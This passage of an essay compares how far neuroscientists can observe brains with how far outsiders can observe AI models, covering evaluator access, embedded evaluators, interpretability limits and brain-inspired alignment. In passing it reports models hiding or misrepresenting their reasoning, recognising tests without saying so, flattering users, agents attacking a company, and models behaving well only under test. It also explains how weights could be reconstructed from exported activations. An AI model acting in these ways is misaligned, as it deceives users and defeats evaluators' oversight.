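If companies keep their best models to themselves, most outsiders will lose even black-box access to them. They will know these models only from what the companies publish and what a few evaluators are free to report. The evaluators' work would also be harder. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, and an evaluator with AL1 access depends heavily on that reasoning.

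### Theft, trade secrets and misuse

Companies have serious reasons to restrict access. A frontier model's weights are among the most valuable files a company owns, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure.

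Outsiders can learn trade secrets even without the weights. Kimi K2.5 calculates all 163,840 scores for the next token from the same 7,168 internal values, so the scores vary in only 7,168 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out that number. Researchers showed in 2024 that a similar analysis could reveal the internal size of a closed commercial model. Companies also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their model's answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

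Access to activations carries a larger risk. Part of a layer multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

Suppose part of a model computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* and *y* are activations and *W* is a matrix of weights. If *x* has 7,168 entries, then 7,168 independent examples of *x*, with the matching *y*, are enough to calculate every number in *W*. A company that let outsiders export unlimited activations would therefore come close to handing over the weights. It could still allow white-box research, but it would need to limit how much raw data leaves its computers.

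Misuse is the third concern. Evaluators may need versions of a model with fewer safeguards, which a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could use for a cyberattack. Providing secure access also takes staff time, which companies have little of shortly before a release.

To weigh these risks, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier companies and evaluation groups. Google supported the project. They define seven categories of risk, such as theft, manipulation of the model and stolen passwords, and rate how much each type of access contributes to them. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the highest risk overall. They rate reading the internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and sending ordinary queries as high risk only for getting around safeguards.

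Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The framework puts reading activations and reading weights in one category, which makes access to activations look riskier than it needs to be. Seeing a limited number of activations on the company's own computers does not let someone steal the model the way copying the weights does.

### Secure ways to give access

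Companies can reduce many of these risks with ordinary precautions. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, security checks on staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can work on a company's premises, or send their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Other industries already use secure reading rooms and supervised visits for sensitive documents.

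Confidential computing is a more technical solution. Special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, and lets outsiders verify which program is running. The company can then load its weights, and the evaluator its tests, into a protected area called a secure enclave, which neither side can freely inspect. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system of this kind. An evaluator would request particular measurements of the model's internal activity, and the system would limit how much information leaves the enclave. This would directly address the risk that someone reconstructs the weights from activations.

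The system is still a design. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the part that takes the measurements. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools also need to become more efficient at large scale. Confidential computing is not yet a solved problem, but companies can already supervise evaluators on site, so theft is no longer a convincing reason to refuse all white-box access.

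### Evaluators with employee-like access

Companies can also give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company do the same. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

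Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before that. Tests just before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and nobody can judge that from the model alone.

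In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them report their conclusions. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public whether it considers a removal justified.

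METR's first results after the announcement show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing about the threshold.

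However, readers can't check most of METR's reasons. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The terms for that assessment let the company remove anything that wasn't already public, a much broader category than those Сизов describes. The newer terms may lead to fuller reports, but they still allow Anthropic to withhold its models' architecture, so even a very open report might omit the dimensions that anyone can look up for Kimi K2.5.

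### What laws and proposals ask for

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies to assess their most capable general-purpose models for serious risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Companies that sign the Code agree to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for outsiders who monitor a model after its release to have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning those versions write out.

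The Code is vaguer about activations. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a company must provide at least AL1, and white-box access goes beyond the current state of the art. Apollo Research thinks the state of the art should already include activations, at least in tests for loss of control. It notes that the Code mentions activations and gradients for a company's own evaluators, and wants official guidelines to extend this access to outside evaluators. The Code's wording allows both readings, so outside evaluators' access will depend on how officials interpret it.

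The United States has no comparable federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and how fast the most capable models advance. Several companies have already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though they could abandon this commitment more easily than a legal requirement.

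The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Their continued access would not depend on a company's goodwill. Under Anthropic's present arrangement, the company chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms with them.

All of these measures are designed for people who check whether a model is dangerous. A neuroscientist who wants to compare a frontier model's activations with brain recordings probably couldn't use any of them to get access. Outside researchers still depend on open-weight models for that work.

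## Is the gap closing? A comparison measure by measure

Neuroscientists are narrowing the observability gap, but unevenly. They have nearly complete wiring maps of some small animals, but they still cannot record most of the activity in large brains. On some measures, though, they have been ahead of outside researchers who study closed AI models from the start, because those researchers see so little of a model's insides.

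The table gives the best results so far. Those in the same column usually come from different individual animals, so no single worm or mouse has provided all of them.

| Measure | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Human | Open-weight model | Closed frontier model through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | about half of all neurons | tens of thousands of neurons | about 1% of the brain's neurons | at most thousands of neurons | every unit | none |
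| Time resolution | about 2 samples a second | about 10 samples a second | single spikes for thousands of neurons, 2 samples a second for a million | single spikes | every step | outputs only |
| Wiring | complete | nearly every neuron, about a third of the synapses | 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | one small sample | complete | secret |
| Connection strength | effects tested for two-thirds of pairs in the head | estimated from synapse counts | rough estimates from synapse size | very little measured | exact | none |
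| Intervention | single neurons | single neurons or cell types | mostly groups of neurons | small patches, in patients | any unit or weight | inputs, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Repeatability | same animal for days | same animal for weeks | same animal for months | same patient, while an implant works | exact | many repeats, until the company changes the model |
| Sharing of the same specimen | public wiring maps | public map of a whole nervous system | public map and recordings of a cubic millimetre | public map of one small sample | anyone with the hardware | any customer, for released models |

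### How close the worm and the fly come

Animals come near an open-weight model only on wiring, and even the worm falls well short on the other measures. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that experimenters have far more access to artificial networks than to even the simplest organisms.

Part of the problem with the worm is that researchers have to combine data from many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40% or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. A model of the worm that takes its wiring from one animal and its responses from another therefore mixes two somewhat different networks. Researchers studying an open-weight AI model don't have this problem, because every downloaded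 copy of it is identical.

Connection strength and intervention matter most for understanding how a network computes, but measuring connection strengths directly is slow. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons. Stimulating each one once, at the worm experiment's pace of one every 30 seconds, would take 35 days without a break. The larval stage lasts less than 30 days, and in ordinary fish the brain is clear enough to film for only the first week or two.

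The wiring map could shorten this work. Most pairs of fly neurons share no synapse, so experimenters could skip them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the number of interactions to measure about 10,000-fold, provided that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. In the worm, some such neurons do affect each other through neuropeptides, so skipping these pairs may miss real interactions.

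### Are neuroscientists catching up with outsiders?

One argument that the gap is closing is that anyone can download the wiring of a fly's nervous system, while companies keep the architecture of their frontier models secret. Neuroscientists can also silence a fly's neurons and watch what happens, but nobody outside the company can do this to the units of a closed model.

Someone who used an electrode to record one neuron in the 1950s already saw more of a brain's internal activity than a customer sees of a closed model's today. The customer scores zero on coverage, wiring and connection strength, so any progress in neuroscience beats that score. Describing this as "catching up" is misleading, because the result reflects how little the companies reveal more than how much neuroscientists can now record.

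Customers have a large advantage in repeatability. Suppose a model does something in a fraction *p* of tests, and a researcher runs *n* independent tests to estimate *p*. The typical error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the true rate is 13%, ten tests give an error of about 11 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Ten thousand tests reduce the error to 0.3 points. A researcher can run 10,000 tests on a chatbot in a day or so, starting each from the same blank conversation. They can also stop a conversation halfway, resend the first half many times, and see how often it ends differently. The MICrONS mouse saw its repeated clips only ten times per session, and it was never in exactly the same state twice.

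The other main objection to the convergence claim is that open-weight models give outsiders complete access to networks that probably resemble the closed ones closely. Neuroscientists similarly study mice partly to learn about people, but they can't read every value in a mouse's brain. However, outsiders can't check how closely an open-weight model resembles a closed one, because the details they would need to compare are secret.

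Whether neuroscience is closing the gap with AI research done outside the developers depends on whether the model's weights are public. A fly researcher can see more of the fly's wiring than a customer can see of a closed chatbot's, but less than the same customer could see of an open-weight model by downloading it.

### Physics changes slowly and decisions change quickly

The two kinds of access also change for different reasons. Physics, money and labor limit what neuroscientists can observe. Mapping takes much less work than it used to. The first worm map took 15 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing a fly neuron took more than 11 hours of human work in 2018, and later about 19 minutes with FlyWire. More money and people would speed things up, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, the attempt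 to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer. But more funding would not stop brain tissue from scattering light or a laser from heating it.

Access to models depends on what companies and governments decide. METR's team got employee-level access at Anthropic the month after Amodei promised it to outside evaluators. Access could disappear just as fast if companies kept their next models for internal use.

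Open weights are an exception to this reversibility. A company can quickly close an interface, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Each open release therefore permanently adds to what outsiders can study, much as a published connectome does, although the released model soon stops being a frontier model.

This makes it pointless to forecast the year in which the two kinds of access will become equal. The number of neurons recorded at least follows a trend that can be extrapolated, although doing so is risky. Companies' past decisions are almost no help in predicting the next one.

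### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

More access is valuable only if researchers can use it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether they could by applying standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood completely.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had removed its casing, photographed it under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. They used this wiring to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording also knew what a correct explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, then changes a stored value or sends a signal, using circuits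 such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers).

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a microprocessor's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, so the chip was only starting them up.

In the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were essential to just one game, and about 200 were essential to two. A transistor essential only to *Donkey Kong* performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that this game happens to need while starting up and the others don't. Researchers who got a similar result in a brain might be tempted to conclude that the damaged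 part was dedicated to one behavior.

The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

- Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as a visual neuron might respond to light. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness.
- An algorithm for finding cell types in wiring diagrams sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
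- Averaging the activity of nearby transistors revealed rhythms like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found some real influences but missed others, including the obvious effect of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers.
- A method that summarised all the transistors' activity as six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither reveals how the chip processes information.

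Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not let researchers understand a brain with these methods. They don't dismiss wiring maps, since the simulation depended on one. They also acknowledge that their experiment was crude. It never isolated a single computation, and they might have done better if they had known to look for adders. The study is good evidence against relying on a standard set of tools, but it can't show that better tools would fail.

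### Was the chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip can run many programs on the same hardware, but a brain's connections are its program, and they change with learning. Brains also have backup circuits that can take over from damaged ones.

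*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, develops this objection. Engineers separate a computer into layers so that a game's programmer doesn't have to think about transistors. It is therefore unsurprising that a transistor's activity has little to do with the game. By contrast, a brain or a language model develops through many small changes that affect the whole system's performance, which seems to tie its parts more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular celebrity, and interpretability researchers have found features in language models that predictably change the output when turned up or down.

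This is a good reason to expect the same tools to work better on brains than on the chip, though even according to the post, they still have limits. Researchers can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer them, but they can't explain a brain or a language model as precisely as an engineer can explain how turning a key starts a car.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept the chip study's result but explain it differently. They argue that even a complete recording of a full game would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer copying the machine would first study how objects move in the game, how points add up and how the picture responds to the joystick, and only then look for the circuits responsible.

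Their example from biology is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this by comparing when the sound reaches each ear. Signals from the two ears would travel along paths of different lengths to cells that respond only when both arrive together, so the cell that responds reveals the direction. Researchers later found much of this arrangement in owls. They were far from having complete access to an owl's brain, but they knew what to look for. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different circuit, so a good analysis of the task still can't replace examining the brain itself.

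NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that Jonas and Kording broke parts of the chip but never fed chosen signals into a part to see what came out. Someone who did this could learn what a transistor does, then a small group of transistors, then an adder, and use the wiring map to put the pieces together. This would probably work for the chip, but it is harder in a brain because nobody knows what the equivalent of an adder is, or whether there is one. In one zebrafish study, researchers destroyed cells with a laser in an area thought to be important for swimming, and the fish swam more often.

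Lindsay proposes testing the tools on artificial neural networks instead of chips. These networks have more in common with brains, and nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers can't steer an analysis towards the answer they expect. They can check an explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment on the network, then running that experiment in full.

### What researchers with full access still can't explain

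Interpretability researchers are already running a version of this test, and their results support the chip study's main conclusion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of access and control that is "simply not possible in biological systems". It defines understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve some other goal such as controlling it. According to the paper, the field is still far from meeting that standard.

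One obstacle is deciding how to divide a network into parts. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as many biological neurons do, so explaining a network unit by unit doesn't work well. Researchers have methods for finding more meaningful parts, but Sharkey and colleagues say these methods lack solid theoretical foundations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

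In one success, researchers worked out how a network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network used a method based on waves, which the researchers recognised only afterwards. But the network was tiny and the task was simple.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a less encouraging example from a large model. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations, although OpenAI's staff could read all of them. Potts, an interpretability researcher who is optimistic about the field, could not point to a clear case of it succeeding in safety.

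The difficulties continued in 2026. Hu and colleagues' warnings about decoding and intervention apply even to researchers with full access, and the companies' own staff have struggled to control their strongest internal models. So far, full access has helped researchers detect particular things, such as the signs Anthropic found that a model knew it was being tested but did not say so, more than it has helped them explain a whole network.

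A short explanation may not exist. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives a hopeful example, an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so a researcher could describe its state with six numbers. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks with broad abilities are so simple. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, even though there are 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks trained to recognise everyday objects can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 numbers, and people can't make sense of the compressed versions.

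Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying how a network learns instead. The code that sets up and trains a network can fit on a few pages, and people understand it. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of brains, whose rules of development and learning may be much simpler than the resulting connections. If they are right, companies could share something more informative than weights, and an open-weight model released without its training data, like Kimi K2.5, may lack part of what researchers need to understand where its abilities came from.

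### Which animal, which observer, which aim

The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of animal and observer. Neuroscience looks well ahead when a worm is compared with a closed chatbot, but far behind when a human brain is compared with Kimi K2.5. Very few evaluators have employee-like access to a closed model, but those who do can observe far more of it than its customers can.

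The purpose of the research matters just as much. For predicting what a system will do, black-box access can be very good, because a researcher can try the exact situations of interest. Predicting brain activity is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 15 seconds. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. If predicting 180 steps ahead requires an error nine times smaller, the number of doublings needed is

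log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9

which means about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms.

Accurate prediction doesn't amount to an explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Transcripts from a closed model have the same weakness, no matter how many a researcher collects. Explaining how a network works usually requires looking inside it and intervening, and an open-weight model is the best available system for doing both.

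Verification is different because it concerns one particular system. A neuroscientist studying how flies detect motion can combine data from many flies. But an evaluator checking whether a new frontier model behaves well only when it recognises a test can't settle that by examining an older open-weight model, even though every value in the older model can be read. The evaluator needs access to the new model, which only its maker can grant.

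## What this means for alignment research that draws on the brain

Neuro-inspired alignment is the attempt to make AI safe using findings about how brains represent, learn, value or cooperate. The observability gap suggests an obvious objection: why should a system that researchers can barely observe guide the design of one that its developers can observe completely? The objection has two premises:

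- Researchers observe so little of a brain that their findings about it are too uncertain to rely on.
- An uncertain finding about brains can't usefully guide the design of a system that researchers can study directly.

The objection works only where both premises are true. For a good deal of the research, at least one is false.

### What a few neurons can establish

Some findings about brains are solid even though they came from very small samples. The best-known example in AI concerns reward. A machine that learns by trial and error can improve its predictions using the difference between what it got and what it expected:

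*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the future reward expected from the previous situation, *V*(*s*′) is the future reward expected from the new one, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wolfram Schultz discovered that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal *δ*. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had independently worked out the same signal for machines. Finding this signal in the brain didn't require recording the whole brain, because the theory makes a precise prediction that researchers can test by recording one neuron at a time.

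Findings about the goal of a large population of neurons are much less certain. Brain-Score is a public ranking of AI models by how well their internal activity predicts recordings from visual cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* plots the scores on nine datasets and finds that they hardly improved in six years. It also cites a study of people listening to podcasts in English. A model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well, although the listeners spoke only English. The study's data therefore can't show which of these two goals, if either, the brain pursues.

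### When an uncertain finding is still useful

An uncertain finding about the brain can still suggest an experiment. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex in cats. Engineers kept the design because it worked, and it would have worked just as well if the account had been wrong. Researchers who build an idea from neuroscience into an artificial network can test it with full access to the network, so a mistaken idea wastes little more than their time.

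This reply depends on having a good test. Researchers can easily test whether a network resists adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool it) by showing it some and counting its mistakes. Testing whether an AI has a lasting concern for people is much harder, because a model that detects the test may behave well only during it. Reading the model's activations helps, but researchers can't yet use them to explain a large model's behaviour, so an AI built on a wrong theory of compassion might still pass every test. The observability objection is therefore weak for research on perception but strong for research on values, where many alignment researchers most want help.

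### What the proposals need

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which Patrick Mineault and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, assesses eight proposals. Six of them use brain data or borrow methods that neuroscientists developed for such data. The figures on available data date from those years.

| Proposal | Data needed | Data available | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train AI on brain recordings | tens to hundreds of hours per person | a few long scanning projects | showing that brain data add something behaviour doesn't |
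| Digital twins of the senses | about 3 to 26 hours of recording | sessions of 3 to 4 hours with Neuropixels | recordings of responses to adversarial images |
| Digital twins of a brain and body | recordings during varied natural behaviour | 3.3 million neuron-hours in public archives | too few neurons recorded in mammals |
| Detailed simulation | complete wiring and the properties of cells and synapses | whole flies, pieces of mammalian cortex | collecting the data, especially proofreading |
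| Infer the brain's goals and rewards | activity and wiring of reward circuits | good data for songbirds, flies and some rodent behaviours | many possible answers fit the same data |
| Borrow methods for interpretability | no new brain data | a large set of methods, many already in use | many methods address noise and missing neurons, which AI researchers don't face |

### Training AI on brain recordings

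The idea behind this proposal is that behaviour shows what someone decided, while brain activity may also show how they reached that decision. A model trained to match both might copy the way people reach an answer instead of finding a shortcut that fails in new situations.

Several groups have trained image classifiers to match recordings from mice or monkeys and found that the classifiers were more accurate on noisy or adversarial images. But most of these studies compared them with ordinary classifiers instead of ones trained to resist attack. Mineault and colleagues simulated the fairer comparison, using a small attack-resistant network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained student networks on it in different ways, then attacked the students. With the smallest training set, students that learned only from the stand-in's outputs classified 45% of the attacked examples correctly. Matching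 the stand-in's internal activity as well raised this to 62%, but training directly on adversarial examples raised it to 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point.

In a second simulation with small photographs, the researchers added noise to the stand-in's activity. The benefit of matching that activity shrank and eventually disappeared, even though the noise never exceeded 10% of the activity's size. The observability gap matters here because real recordings are noisy and cover few of the neurons involved. A digital twin could help by pooling many recordings to average out the noise.

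Most of the brain data on language and moral judgement come from fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow and averages over at least tens of thousands of neurons at each point. Researchers have used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to improve speech models, including on tasks that depend on meaning. Another group fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, though the dataset may have been too small.

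Researchers can also ask people what they think, which yields information faster than recording their brains does. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, while the best fMRI system that Mineault and colleagues list extracts about 7. By that measure, it takes more than five and a half hours in a scanner to match one hour of talking. Electrodes implanted in the brain extract up to 13 bits per second but require surgery. Brain data are therefore worth collecting only for things people can't or won't report, such as intuitions, hidden motives or an intention to deceive.

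### Twins and simulations

Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies of digital twins like the MICrONS mouse's and found that accuracy rises with recording time along an S-shaped curve:

share of explainable variation predicted = *σ*(*a* log *t* + *c*)

where *t* is recording time, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to each brain area, and *σ* is a function that climbs from 0 to 1. Reaching 80% takes an estimated 3 hours in a macaque monkey's V1, 8 hours in a mouse's V1, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in the macaque. The first is already feasible in one session. These are best-case figures, because most of the studies trained and tested their models on similar still images.

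A twin of a whole brain and body is far more demanding. Public archives hold 3.3 million neuron-hours of animal recordings, but recording all 70 million neurons of one mouse would produce that many in less than three minutes. Modellers may not need to record every neuron if activity follows a limited number of patterns. Mineault and colleagues estimate about 30 patterns in the worm and between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. If the mouse figure is near a million, relying on these patterns would simplify the task only slightly.

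Detailed simulation needs less recording and much more mapping. Computers can already run networks with as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but researchers lack the data to put in them. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading an electron microscopy map of a mouse brain would take 300,000 to a million person-years. They extrapolate that a human map made this way would cost at least $20 trillion. They also cite an estimate that protein barcodes could cut the cost of a mouse map to $7 million, plus $10 million for equipment, if barcodes make human proofreading unnecessary. A simulation would still need synaptic strengths and cell properties, which researchers would have to either measure or predict from images, using something like the compiler Kording and colleagues propose.

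### Working out what the brain rewards

An AI with a badly chosen goal may pursue it at everyone's expense, so some researchers want to know what goals evolution gave animals that cooperate. Dopamine recordings seem to offer a way to find out. Rearranging the equation for *δ* gives

*r* = *δ* − *γV*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*)

so anyone who records *δ* and knows what the animal expects can calculate the reward. The difficulty is that nobody can read *V* directly. When an animal fully expects a drink, *δ* is about zero whether it values the drink a lot or a little.

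Rewards in animals are also more complicated than a single number. Mineault and colleagues point out that animals have many separate drives, that these change with age, and that most weaken as the animal satisfies them. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but may be unpleasant to one that has had enough. An AI with goals like these would have less reason to pursue any one of them to an extreme.

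Researchers can trace a learned reward through a brain circuit in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Areas of its forebrain compare its singing with the tutor's song and pass the result to dopamine neurons, which fire in a burst when a note sounds better than expected and pause when it sounds worse. No one has traced anything comparable for kindness or fairness in people.

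### The case for mapping social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that neuroscientists are looking for such drives in the wrong place. He divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the human brain, and starts with almost no built-in knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and supplies the rewards that train the rest. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice to innate drives in the steering subsystem. He aims to understand how these drives work, edit them, and build versions of them into AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this view.

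Genes can't specify in advance which of a person's neurons will come to represent the thought that a friend is upset, because the brain learns that concept after birth. Yet something innate seems to make the thought unpleasant. Byrnes calls the puzzle of how this happens a symbol grounding problem. A wiring map could rule out some explanations, but researchers would still have to come up with the right one.

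Byrnes argued for such maps in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). A map of the cortex mostly shows the result of learning, much like the weights of a trained network, and reveals its learning method only indirectly. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits, each built for its own job, so their wiring should reveal more about what they do. If so, better maps would help more with designing an AI's motives than with making it cleverer. Byrnes complains that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) also criticises the field's bias towards the cortex, arguing that the cortex controls behaviour only through older structures below it.

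In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so comparing the maps might show which circuits vary with social behaviour. The plan relies on expansion microscopy and barcodes, and would produce the first mouse brain map by the end of the second year.

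The price looks very optimistic. At about $30 million per brain, a mouse map would cost 43 cents per neuron, which leaves almost nothing for proofreading. Recent zebrafish work cost roughly $100 per neuron. Marblestone and Payne also have a stake in the plan. Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the barcodes, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set up E11 Bio. But even at ten times the price, the project would cost $1.5 billion, which is small compared with what companies spend on AI.

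### Do existing data cover these regions?

The best data on mammalian brains mostly come from outside the regions this research needs, such as the hypothalamus. MICrONS covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and the million-neuron recordings reach only about 600 micrometres below the brain's surface, while the hypothalamus is at the base of the brain. Marblestone and Payne write that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

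Electrodes can reach deep structures. The International Brain Laboratory recorded 75,708 well-isolated neurons across 279 areas of the mouse brain, but that averages only about 270 per area, pooled from many animals. The mice were also working alone on a visual task for water, so the recordings reveal little about social drives.

Flies and larval zebrafish are much better covered. The fish is particularly relevant because it has a hypothalamus and a brainstem, and researchers are mapping the wiring of a fish whose brain activity they recorded. But a six-day-old larva is too young to show much social behaviour.

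Smaller experiments can make progress without a complete map. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) identified a circuit behind the tendency of isolated mice to seek more company when they meet others again. This suggests that the need for company works somewhat like hunger. Byrnes is looking for this kind of result, although wanting company is very different from caring about one's companions.

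If genes specify innate circuits, the circuits should be similar in every animal of a species, so researchers can combine data from many mice more safely than they can for the cortex. But a wiring diagram may be least complete in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes most wants to use one. The hypothalamus makes many neuropeptides, including oxytocin, which affects bonding in prairie voles, and in the worm, neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. Byrnes accepts that a connectome isn't enough and hopes to combine it with maps of neuropeptides and their receptors.

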